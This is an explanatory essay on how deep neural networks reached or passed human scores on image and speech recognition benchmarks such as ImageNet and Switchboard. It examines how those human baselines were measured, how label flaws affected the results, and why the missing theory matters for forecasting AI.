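# Deep learning's gains on perception tasks, the missing theory, and what they mean for forecasting AI

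## Neural networks, perception tasks and the claim at issue

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The programs are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the units. Around 2010, these networks were poor at naming objects in photographs, transcribing speech and matching faces. Within about five years, they scored as well as people on standard tests of some of these tasks, and better on a few. Engineers achieved this with cheap graphics chips and large collections of labelled data, but without a theory that explained why the method worked so well. Researchers still have no accepted theory, so anyone who forecasts AI from these gains is extending a trend whose causes are only partly understood.

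### How a network computes and learns

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which a panel of scientists wrote for the US Department of Defense, contains a short account for outsiders. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

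The unit then applies a non-linear function to z. A common choice, the rectified linear unit, outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1, z is 0.5, and so is the output. If the bias is −1 instead, z is −0.6 and the output is 0. Without a non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula, so extra layers would add nothing.

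The weights and biases are the network's parameters. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer has one unit for each pixel (or three, one for each colour) and the last has one unit for each possible answer. A network that sorts objects into 1,000 categories has 1,000 output units, and a final calculation turns their outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, like probabilities.

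Training sets the parameters, which start at random values. The program runs a labelled example through the network and computes the error by comparing the output with the correct answer. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first to find how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, which is called back-propagation. Finally, it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For example, if a network has a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 2, the output is 1 and the error, counted as half the squared difference, is 0.5. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −2, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises to 0.7. The output is then 1.4 and the error 0.18. Real training does this for millions of parameters at once, averages the corrections over small random batches of examples, and goes through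 the whole collection tens of times.

A low error on the training examples is little evidence that a network will do well on new ones, since a large enough network could store the training examples. Engineers test the finished network on examples they kept out of training. Performance on new examples is called generalisation, and most of the theoretical puzzle is why it is so good. A benchmark is a fixed set of such test items with agreed answers, which lets different groups compare their systems.

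A layer that connects every unit to every pixel needs many parameters, even for a small image. In one of JASON's examples, the image is 28 by 28 pixels and the next layer has 24 by 24 units. Connecting each of the 576 units to all 784 pixels would take more than 450,000 parameters. A convolutional network connects each unit only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and uses the same 25 weights and one bias for every patch, so it needs only 26 parameters. Sharing weights this way relies on an assumption, built in by the designers, that an edge or an eye looks much the same anywhere in the picture. Each shared set of weights detects one feature. A layer has several such sets, and later layers combine simple features into more complicated ones.

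### Perception tasks and how to score them

A perception task means turning raw sensory data (pixels, sound) into a label, a transcript or a match. People do this without effort but cannot say how, which is what made perception so hard to program. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton class object recognition as a "system 1" task, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast thinking that feels effortless. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) invite the reader to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, and remark that the field invented deep learning because this is so difficult.

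Sejnowski (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Blocks World, an early test setting in which all objects were identically painted rectangular solids under fixed lighting. Programmers wrote methods by hand that worked there, but these did not carry over to real scenes. According to VanRullen (2017), in *Perception Science in the Age of Deep Neural Networks*, perception seemed for decades "virtually impossible to match in artificial systems".

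The tasks on which networks caught up were also narrow, meaning that each was a fixed task with one kind of input and one way of scoring. A network trained to match faces cannot transcribe a sentence, and it may do badly on faces in conditions its training examples did not cover. Bengio and colleagues say that training on labelled examples tends to produce specialised systems that are often brittle outside their domain.

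A common score for systems that label photographs is top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's five guesses. The rule is lenient because a photograph often shows several things but carries one label. Suppose a photograph is labeled "leopard", and the five highest of a network's 1,000 outputs are jaguar 0.41, cheetah 0.22, leopard 0.18, snow leopard 0.07 and tiger 0.04. The image counts as correct because "leopard" is on the list, even though the first guess is wrong. Had the label been "lynx", it would have counted as an error. If 6 images in 100 are errors, the top-5 error is 6%. Five random guesses among 1,000 categories would miss 99.5% of the time, so 6% is a real achievement. Still, a network's low top-5 error does not show that its first guesses are right. A network that called every leopard a jaguar first and a leopard third would have a perfect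 top-5 score on leopards.

The same goes for the human baseline, which is the score people get on a benchmark under stated conditions. A system that beats it has done better than those people on those items under that scoring rule.

### The claim

People usually make three claims together: neural networks reached or passed human scores on narrow perception tasks, fast hardware and large datasets made this possible, and nobody could have derived the result from theory. Each claim needs different evidence, and one could be wrong while the others are true.

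JASON put forward all three in January 2017. The panel had reviewed unclassified basic research for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and academics gave most of its briefings. This was an outside assessment, but it relied on what people in the field told the panel.

JASON found that deep networks had exceeded typical human performance on many tasks, including face recognition, object detection and speech understanding. *The science of deep learning* (Baraniuk, Donoho and Gavish, 2020) likewise describes a decade of record results in publicly organised challenges. JASON also reports that the error rate for "image captioning" fell from 25% to about 3% between 2011 and 2015, compared with about 5% for people, but those figures appear to be for naming the object in a photograph, which is much simpler than describing a scene.

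The panel wrote of the "broad and unforeseen successes" of a technology that was decades old. The basic parts, including convolution and back-propagation, were in place by the 1980s, but for more than twenty years researchers lacked labelled datasets large enough to train on and hardware fast enough to do the training. The hardware came from video graphics. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many simple calculations in parallel, which suits both drawing images on a screen and back-propagation because both consist largely of matrix arithmetic.

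Bengio and colleagues also call GPUs and large datasets "key enablers", but they add free software that made networks easy to build, and some changes to the networks themselves. The rectified linear unit made deep networks much easier to train, which they describe as a pleasant surprise. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, made networks less prone to memorising their training data. They also point out that deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, so size cannot be the full explanation. It seems that chips and data were necessary, but that their share of the gain is an open question.

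The statement about theory is the strongest of the three. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) describes many neural-network methods as "understood only at a heuristic level", meaning that engineers know from experience that certain training procedures with large datasets will give excellent results. Sejnowski goes further and says the results "should not be possible" according to existing theory. He has two expectations in mind. Networks had far more parameters than the size of their training sets seemed to justify, so they should have memorised the examples and failed on new ones. The error, as a function of the parameters, also has many local minima, so a training procedure that only ever reduces the error should have got stuck in a bad one. Neither happened, even with the small networks of the 1980s. A partial explanation for the second surprise is that in a space of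 very many dimensions most flat points are saddle points, where the error can still be reduced by moving in some direction.

Ten years after the 2016 paper, Simon and colleagues write that there is still no unified framework explaining why or how networks learn so well. But they wrote their paper to argue that such a theory is on its way.

### JASON on an immature technology

The panel treated the lack of understanding as more than an academic gap. It drew on the computer scientist Mary Shaw's 1990 account of how engineering disciplines mature. A field begins as a craft practiced by talented individuals, then becomes commercial, with skilled people following procedures found by trial and error. It becomes professional engineering only when a science supports those procedures. Compiler writing (making programs that translate code for a machine) had reached the final stage. JASON put deep learning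 "somewhere early in the second stage" and summed up its practitioners' attitude as a dogma: "When it works, it is not necessary to understand why or how."

This was a problem for a defence department because of what the panel called the "ilities": reliability, maintainability, verifiability and so on. JASON considered the code that runs a network to be ordinary software, which engineers can manage with ordinary discipline if they make the effort. The millions of learned parameters are harder to manage. Two networks trained for the same job on different data, or on the same data in a different order, end up with different parameters and will probably disagree on rare cases. Nobody can tell from the parameters how a network will respond to every input. The panel's best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda that a network labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added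 a faint pattern chosen to push the output towards the wrong answer, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though the picture looked almost the same to a person. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists therefore named validation, the work of establishing that a system is safe and reliable, as a major obstacle to military use.

JASON suspected that the problem might be intrinsic, in which case deep learning would not mature as compilers had. That was a judgement, and the panda example does not settle it, because one failure shows that a network can go wrong in an odd way but not how often it will do so in use.

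The panel also distinguished sharply between success on particular tasks and artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Since then, general-purpose multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text, have taken on perception tasks and many others. One can therefore now check the 2017 answers about how narrow success relates to general ability against events.

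### What "theory" can mean

When people say that deep learning lacks a theory, they may be missing any of three things.

They may want a guarantee about error on new data. Classical statistical learning theory offers bounds, which hold with high probability if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + penalty for complexity

In the simplest textbook version, a program with N possible settings and n training examples has a penalty of about √(ln N / 2n). For a network with 10 million 32-bit parameters and a million training images, N is 2 to the power of 320 million and the penalty is about 10.5. The theorem then guarantees only that a network with no training errors will be wrong on at most 1,050% of new images, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The example is crude and theorists have better methods,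 but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a wider family of bounds may also be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

The classical theorems left good generalisation by large models unexplained, but they did not rule it out, since a bound that gives no guarantee of good performance does not imply bad performance. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) recounts that people also read the theory as a forecast that large models would overfit, which means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones. That forecast was an intuition built on the theorems, and it was wrong. Sejnowski's "should not be possible" is too strong if it refers to the theorems alone.

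Others may want an explanation of the mechanism, including what inside a trained network makes it perform well and why training produced it. Bengio and colleagues sketch one when they say they believe that deep networks excel by combining features from one layer into more abstract features in the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the details by examining the parts of trained networks, and have found many whose function they can recognise. Simon and colleagues call this work largely qualitative so far, and it doesn't provide an error rate. Such an explanation matters for other reasons. For example, the philosophers Räz and Beisbart (2022) argue in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that scientists who use a network they cannot explain are limited in what they can explain with it.

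A forecaster mostly wants to predict, before training, what error a network will reach given its size, data and computation. A scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, data or training computation, can supply that number without explaining the cause. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws next to the laws of Kepler and Boyle. The comparison is apt, since astronomers could use Kepler's laws to work out where a planet would be decades before Newton explained those laws. JASON's word "unforeseen" refers to the lack of such predictions. Sejnowski writes that no one knew in the 1980s how well the learning methods would scale as networks grew. A reliable curve would have shown this, even if the theorems about generalisation had stayed as loose as they were.

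## Image recognition tests against human scores

The best-known evidence that networks caught up with people comes from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in naming what a photograph shows. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs filed under nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of ImageNet's nearly 22,000 categories. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, then submitted up to five answers for each of at least 100,000 test photographs, whose labels the organisers withheld. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories and about 20,000 photographs.

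*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the photographs were labelled. The organisers typed each category name, such as "whippet", into image search engines in several languages and collected the results. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to say whether each picture matched its category. Pictures with a convincing majority of yes votes were kept. When the organisers checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found only five wrong labels.

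The workers answered a yes-or-no question, whereas the contestants had to choose among 1,000 categories. If the workers confirmed that a photograph showed a desk, "desk" became its only correct answer, even if a monitor and a keyboard were also visible. The lenient top-5 rule partly made up for this, but the labelling method became a problem once error rates were small.

### The winning errors

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error |
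|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America, with the University of Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | 3.6% |

All these entries used only the training photographs that the organisers provided. The early winners trained a classifier on image features that engineers had designed by hand. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, was a convolutional network, run on GPUs, that learned its features from the photographs. The next-best team in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the contest would have shown no progress that year without AlexNet. A version of AlexNet trained on extra ImageNet photographs reached 15.3%, and many accounts quote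 that number instead.

The gap is too large to be explained by chance. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the test results and put AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8%, with 99.9% confidence. The categories changed somewhat in 2011 and again in 2012, so the first few figures are not strictly comparable. The test then stayed the same through 2014, while the winning error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority followed AlexNet in using deep convolutional networks.

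A smaller contest had produced a better-than-human result a year before AlexNet. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark of 2011 required systems to sort photographs of single road signs into 43 classes. A group of convolutional networks from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, got 99.46% right by combining their outputs. People averaged 98.84%, and the best individual scored 99.22%. The networks therefore made less than half as many errors as the average person, and about 30% fewer than the best one. This is good evidence about a very narrow task, since road signs come in a few standard designs that authorities chose to be easy to tell apart, unlike most objects in everyday photographs.

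### One practised person

The human score on ImageNet came from much less testing. When the 2014 results arrived, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in the Stanford group that organised the contest, wondered how well people would do. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) explains why people would not score 100%. The workers who labelled the images had confirmed Border Terriers one picture at a time, without having to tell them from every other breed on the list, and some labels were wrong.

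Karpathy built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and let the user choose five categories. He reports that others who tried it got stuck at error rates of 13 to 15%, mostly because they overlooked categories, so he decided to train himself. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute, though some breeds of dog took him several minutes. His error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. If the two were equally good, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

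A second annotator practised on 100 photographs, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same pictures. In nearly half of these errors, the annotator had not noticed that the right category was on the list. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that a person needs considerable training to compete on this test. Researchers took the 5.1% error of the better annotator, Karpathy, as "human-level performance".

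In early 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% and a Google team 4.8%, and both said they had done better than people. But the gap between 4.94% and Karpathy's 5.1% amounts to two or three photographs in 1,500, and given sampling error alone, his true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 6%. At the end of the year ResNet won the contest with an error of 3.57%, which is below that whole range, so it very probably did beat him under the contest's rules.

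One could still ask why the comparison should be with him. The forecasting research group AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), had five untrained people try the same web page, without a time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, which is a top-5 error of 19%. The date at which networks "passed humans" depends on which of these people one picks:

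- AlexNet passed the median untrained person in 2012.
- Clarifai's network just passed the second Stanford annotator in 2013, on a comparison with only 258 photographs.
- GoogLeNet passed all five untrained people in 2014.
- The networks of 2015 passed Karpathy.

Combining two people's answers gives a stronger human baseline. Both Stanford annotators labelled 204 of the same photographs. If an answer counts as right when either annotator got it, the human error drops to 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on those photographs. This measure is generous to the humans, since nobody had to decide which annotator to believe, and 2.4% of 204 is only five photographs. But most winning entries also combined several networks by averaging their outputs. "Superhuman" therefore meant that a group of networks had beaten one person with a few hours' practice. A panel of experts might have done considerably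 better.

### Different mistakes

Karpathy and GoogLeNet got similar numbers of photographs right, but their errors were mostly on different ones. Both were right on the same 1,352 of the 1,500 photographs and wrong on the same 30. Karpathy alone was right on about 72, and GoogLeNet alone on about 46.

About two-thirds of his mistakes came from not knowing the categories well enough, and better training would remove many of them. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of his mistakes to difficulty telling apart similar kinds of dog, monkey, snake or bird, and another 24% to his not realising that the right category existed. In a further 5%, the 13 examples gave too narrow an idea of the category. For instance, a person might reject "Kelpie" for a brown dog because every Kelpie in the examples was black.

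Confusing breeds accounted for only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors. It failed more often on things that people find easy. About a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. Karpathy made no errors of this kind, and could infer a mostly hidden quill from a few feathers near a hand. Another 13% of the network's errors involved photographs with colour or contrast filters, an early sign of the weakness on distorted images that laboratory experiments later measured. The network also missed objects shown as paintings, sketches or plush toys. Both GoogLeNet and Karpathy had difficulty with pictures of many objects, because the label could refer to any of them.

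The same pattern appears in the contest as a whole. The organisers took the best result any team achieved on each category from 2012 to 2014. These scores were perfect on 121 categories, including red foxes and stingrays. The lowest, down to 59%, were on categories such as hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. The average was 97.0% for natural things and 92.8% for man-made things.

The choice of categories therefore affects whether people or networks score higher. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, for a total of about 120 breeds, to test fine distinctions. That was a reasonable aim, but about an eighth of the benchmark then consisted of questions that most people cannot answer without study. If the list had included more tools and kitchenware and fewer dog breeds, Karpathy would probably have beaten GoogLeNet by more, and networks would have needed longer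 to match his score.

### New photographs

By then, researchers had been improving their networks against the same ImageNet photographs for years. They could have been choosing designs that happened to suit those pictures, in which case part of the progress would not have carried over to new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by making a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for pictures uploaded in a similar period, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions, and assembled 10,000 photographs. Then they ran dozens of published systems on them, from the hand-designed methods that preceded AlexNet to the best networks of 2018.

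Every system did worse. The best network's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its first answer matches the label, fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy from 96% to 90%. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Judging by the contest's past results, the loss in top-5 accuracy equaled about five years of progress.

The order of the systems hardly changed, however. A straight line describes the relation well:

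new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A network with 60% top-1 accuracy on the old photographs should get about 46% on the new ones, and a network with 80% should get about 69%. The better network's lead grows from 20 points to 22. Later networks lost the least accuracy on the new photographs, whereas they would have lost the most if engineers had merely fitted their designs to the old ones. Chance in the selection of the 10,000 photographs could explain about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues favor the explanation that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool, the networks scored almost exactly what they had on the old photographs.

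The results on the new set strengthen the claim that networks improved, since ten years of gains carried over to pictures nobody had tuned for, but they weaken the claim about people. The 2018 network's top-5 error on the new set was about 10%, twice Karpathy's 5.1% on the original set. A benchmark score that changes this much with small details of how workers filter pictures is too unstable to compare with a human score to a tenth of a percent. However, Karpathy had not labelled the new photographs, so only a new human test could show whether they were harder for people as well.

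### More than one right answer

The labels were also in doubt. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the 50,000 validation photographs, a public set on which most papers report their results. They kept the original label if every network in a varied group agreed with it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five people judged the original label and the networks' suggestions. They saw up to eight labels at once, so they could compare "school bus" with "passenger car" and pick the better one. A photograph could end up with several correct labels or with none. About 29% of the photographs left with at least one label showed several objects or belonged to categories that mean the same thing, such as ImageNet's separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

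The team then scored the networks again, counting a first answer as right if it matched any of the new labels. Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 of a point on the new ones for the weaker half of the networks, but only 0.51 for the stronger half. Much of the recent progress on the old labels had therefore come from learning the habits of the labelling process rather than from better recognition. For example, most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a system that named one of the visible objects at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. Human annotators had little chance to learn such habits from 13 examples.

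Several of the newest networks also scored higher against the new judgements from the relabelling than the original labels did. When a network and the original label disagreed and only one was right, it was now more often the network.

So the study weakens the case that gains after about 2018 meant much, and strengthens the case that the networks were highly accurate. Raters could accept only labels that a network or the original benchmark had suggested, but this can't have mattered much, because the suggestions covered 97% of the labels that experts separately gave to 256 photographs. The study did not measure how well a person does on the full task.

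Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) report by far the most careful human comparison on the benchmark in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of the researchers first went through about 40,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from the new sets built by Recht and colleagues. For each photograph, they judged whether each answer given by any of 72 networks was correct. They found more than one correct label on 18% of the ImageNet photographs. These judgments allowed them to use multi-label accuracy, which allows a system one answer per photograph and accepts any correct label.

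There were good reasons to replace the older scores, top-1 and top-5 accuracy, with multi-label accuracy. Top-1 accuracy marks a network wrong for answering "gown" when a wedding picture is labeled "picket fence". Top-5 accuracy is too lenient, since five guesses can cover every type of turtle in ImageNet, and a network can get credit without telling them apart. For the typical network, multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points above top-1 and 7.4 points below top-5.

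Five members of the research team then trained for about two months. They practised on the hard groups, such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays, with immediate feedback, wrote a guide with entries for 431 categories, and consulted a dog-show judge. In the test, each labelled 2,000 photographs in random order, 1,000 from ImageNet and 1,000 from the new set, and could consult the guide and 100 examples per category. The typical labeller spent 36 hours on the test.

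| Multi-label accuracy | ImageNet, all | New set, all | ImageNet, objects only | New set, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a smaller version of the 2015 design | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network in the study | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Lowest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Highest of the five people | 97.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

On the original photographs, the best network, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored higher than two of the five people and lower than the other three. One of those three led by only 0.2 points, effectively a tie. The best person's lead of 1.8 points was probably real, since a test on the paired answers found a 3.7% chance of a difference that large if the two were equally accurate. On the new photographs, all five people beat every network. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects,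 the people were clearly ahead on both sets. All ten photographs that every person got wrong showed animals, nine of them dogs. Of the 27 that every network got wrong, 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

The test also showed that the new photographs were not harder for people, a question Recht and colleagues had left open. People's scores changed by less than one point between the two sets, while the networks' scores fell by 5 to 8 points. With the better labels, this drop was smaller than the 11 to 14 points in the earlier study, so the labels caused some, but not all, of the original drop.

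The audit by Shankar and colleagues weakens the "superhuman" claim most. They report that their labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, whose makers had announced that they had passed people. ResNet's win over Karpathy stands as a top-5 score, but it did not mean that networks recognised things as well as a well-prepared person. The labellers were testing their own thesis, and three of the five had seen the test photographs and their labels while marking the networks' answers, so their scores could be biased. However, those three stayed away from the data for six months before training, and the other two, who had never seen the photographs, did at least as well as the best network. A fairer objection is that few people would spend months learning ImageNet's categories. Networks had been ahead of ordinary people since 2012 or 2014, mainly because most people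 don't know the names of 120 dog breeds.

### The mistakes that remained

By 2022 the networks made so few mistakes that researchers could examine every one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a network with 3 billion parameters on the roughly 20,000 ImageNet photographs with multiple labels. It made 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers examined them using the earlier labelling guide and image searches, discussed each disagreement and voted. They decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct or debatable, or the label was at fault. In one case, the network had classified a car as a taxi, though the car had no obvious sign of being one. A reviewer recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model and number plate.

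That left 378 mistakes and raised the network's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. Most were confusions between similar things. But the reviewers rated about 41% of the 378 as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. In one case, the network labeled a tray of cut dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes occurred on slightly under 1% of the photographs.

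On balance, the 2022 label review strengthens the claim that networks reached the human range. The network's corrected score of 97.9% is slightly above the 97.3% of the best human labeller in 2020, but the comparison is not fair. The reviewers corrected the labels by checking the network's apparent mistakes, which could raise its score but not lower it, and nobody rechecked the human labellers' answers in the same way. The major errors weaken the claim, because a network can have the same error rate as an expert and still make mistakes that the expert would not.

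### ImageNet in 2025 and 2026

The contest ended in 2017, but researchers have kept using its photographs. Top-1 accuracy passed 90% by 2022, leaving little room for improvement. Since roughly a fifth to a third of the pictures have more than one good label, a network gains its last few points partly by matching the one the original workers happened to confirm. Better labels solve this only for a while. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that each new network gives some correct answers that no reviewer has considered, so experts have to review the labels again. They proposed a much smaller test of 68 photographs on which several leading networks had made major errors, and which future networks should get almost entirely right.

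In 2025 and 2026, ImageNet accuracy is mainly useful to researchers who compare designs for vision networks and want a familiar measure. Developers of general-purpose multimodal models seldom quote it, and prefer tests in which a model answers questions about charts, diagrams and documents. A high ImageNet score from such a model would also be hard to interpret, because the validation photographs and their labels have been public for more than a decade, and a developer who trains on web data can't easily rule out that the training data included them.

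## Speech and face recognition tests against human scores

The human score on ImageNet came from one practised volunteer. Speech researchers could measure professionals, because companies pay people to transcribe recordings. Microsoft did so in 2016 and IBM in 2017, using the same telephone calls, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether machines had matched the professionals.

### Word error rate

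The usual score for a transcript is its word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with a reference version and counts the differences:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Suppose a caller says "I think he was in Dallas last week", which is eight words, and the transcript reads "think he is in Dallas the last week". The word "I" is missing, "is" has replaced "was", and "the" is extra. Three errors in eight words give an error rate of 37.5%. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%. Every error counts equally, so writing "Dulles" for "Dallas" raises the rate as much as dropping "I".

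Scorers have to decide beforehand whether "gonna" matches "going to" and whether "2" matches "two". These rules can affect error rates more than the differences between systems do. *OpenWER* (2026) reports mean error rates of 35.7%, 39.6% and 43.4% across a range of languages, depending only on which of three sets of rules the scorer applied.

### The dispute over Switchboard

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s in which strangers discuss a set topic. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a test from 2.1 hours of such calls, with 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. It added a similar amount from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The test was hard because people on the telephone hesitate, correct themselves and slur their words. Early statistical systems got more than half the words in conversations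 wrong. In the few years leading up to the mid-2010s, the best published error rate on Switchboard fell from 14% to 8.0% and then to 6.6%.

Researchers usually gave the human error rate as 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft traced that number to a 1997 paper, which credited it to a "personal communication" and gave no data. They therefore measured human error themselves for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Every week, Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company, where one person typed up each recording and a second listened and corrected the text. One week the team added the NIST calls to the batch without comment. The professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

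The lead on Switchboard was about 20 words in 21,400, and standard significance tests showed no difference between people and machine. The system also combined several networks. On their own, these had error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% on Switchboard, so none matched the professionals.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM thought a 5.9% error rate looked high for people. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, they asked the transcription company Appen for more careful transcripts. Appen knew about the experiment, picked three transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each spent 12 to 14 times the length of the audio, or roughly 45 to 50 hours, and a senior colleague then checked their work.

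| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals, routine work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Appen transcriber 1, before and after the check | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Appen transcriber 2, before and after the check | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen transcriber 3, before and after the check | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |

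IBM took the best checked transcript, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as human performance and said that its own system had not reached it. Choosing the best of three after seeing the scores favours the humans a little. This matters only on Switchboard, where the first transcriber had a higher error rate than both systems before the check and a slightly higher one than IBM's after it. All three transcribers beat both systems comfortably on CallHome, even before the check.

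The types of error explain much of the disagreement. On CallHome, Microsoft's professionals left out 6.5% of the words, while the system left out 3.3%. But they wrote down a wrong word 4.1% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the system. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have skipped words they were unsure of, or worked under time pressure. Saon and colleagues found far fewer omissions in their best transcript, and think this accounts for the lower human error. So the system matched the professionals on CallHome largely because they left out more words, even though it was worse at recognising words.

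The transcribers also worked under different conditions. Microsoft's professionals received the calls as short, separate snippets with one side of the conversation, just as the system did. IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, which helps with an unfamiliar name or accent. Microsoft's comparison is a reasonable test of whether software can replace routine commercial transcription. But "human parity" suggests that software recognises speech as well as people can, and the comparison is a poor test of that.

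People might do better than even IBM's figure, since one could hire more transcribers or let them confer, as Stolcke and Droppo (2017) point out in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. On similar calls, very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites an earlier study in which 95% of the disagreements between careful transcribers were "judgment calls" about contractions, hesitations and rapid or unclear speech. Below about 5%, a system's score on Switchboard therefore depends more and more on guessing the choices made by whoever wrote the reference transcript.

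### Similar mistakes

Karpathy and GoogLeNet had made most of their ImageNet errors on different photographs. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on Microsoft's system, found much more overlap in speech. Speakers who were difficult for the professionals were usually difficult for the machine too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both made most of their errors on short words, such as "I", "it", "and" and "was". The main difference was that the system often mistook "uh", which speakers use to show they haven't finished, for "uh-huh", which listeners use to encourage the other person to go on. It did so 45 times on CallHome, compared with 5 times for the professionals. These mistakes add only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, but they would matter to a program that has to know whose turn it is to speak.

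At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed attendees the correct version of a sentence beside a human transcript and a machine transcript, and asked which transcript was the human one. The attendees, most of whom knew something about speech processing, were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which is not clearly better than guessing. They saw one sentence at a time and did not hear the audio, so the result is weak evidence about longer passages.

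Stolcke and Droppo also examined a flaw that IBM had pointed out in the test. Of the 40 Switchboard speakers, 36 also appear in the training recordings, so networks could have learned their voices. The system made more errors on the four new speakers, 7.5% compared with 5.9%. But the professional transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed a similar gap, 7.7% compared with 6.0%. The four were apparently just harder to understand, although with so few speakers, a modest advantage from having trained on the other voices could go unnoticed.

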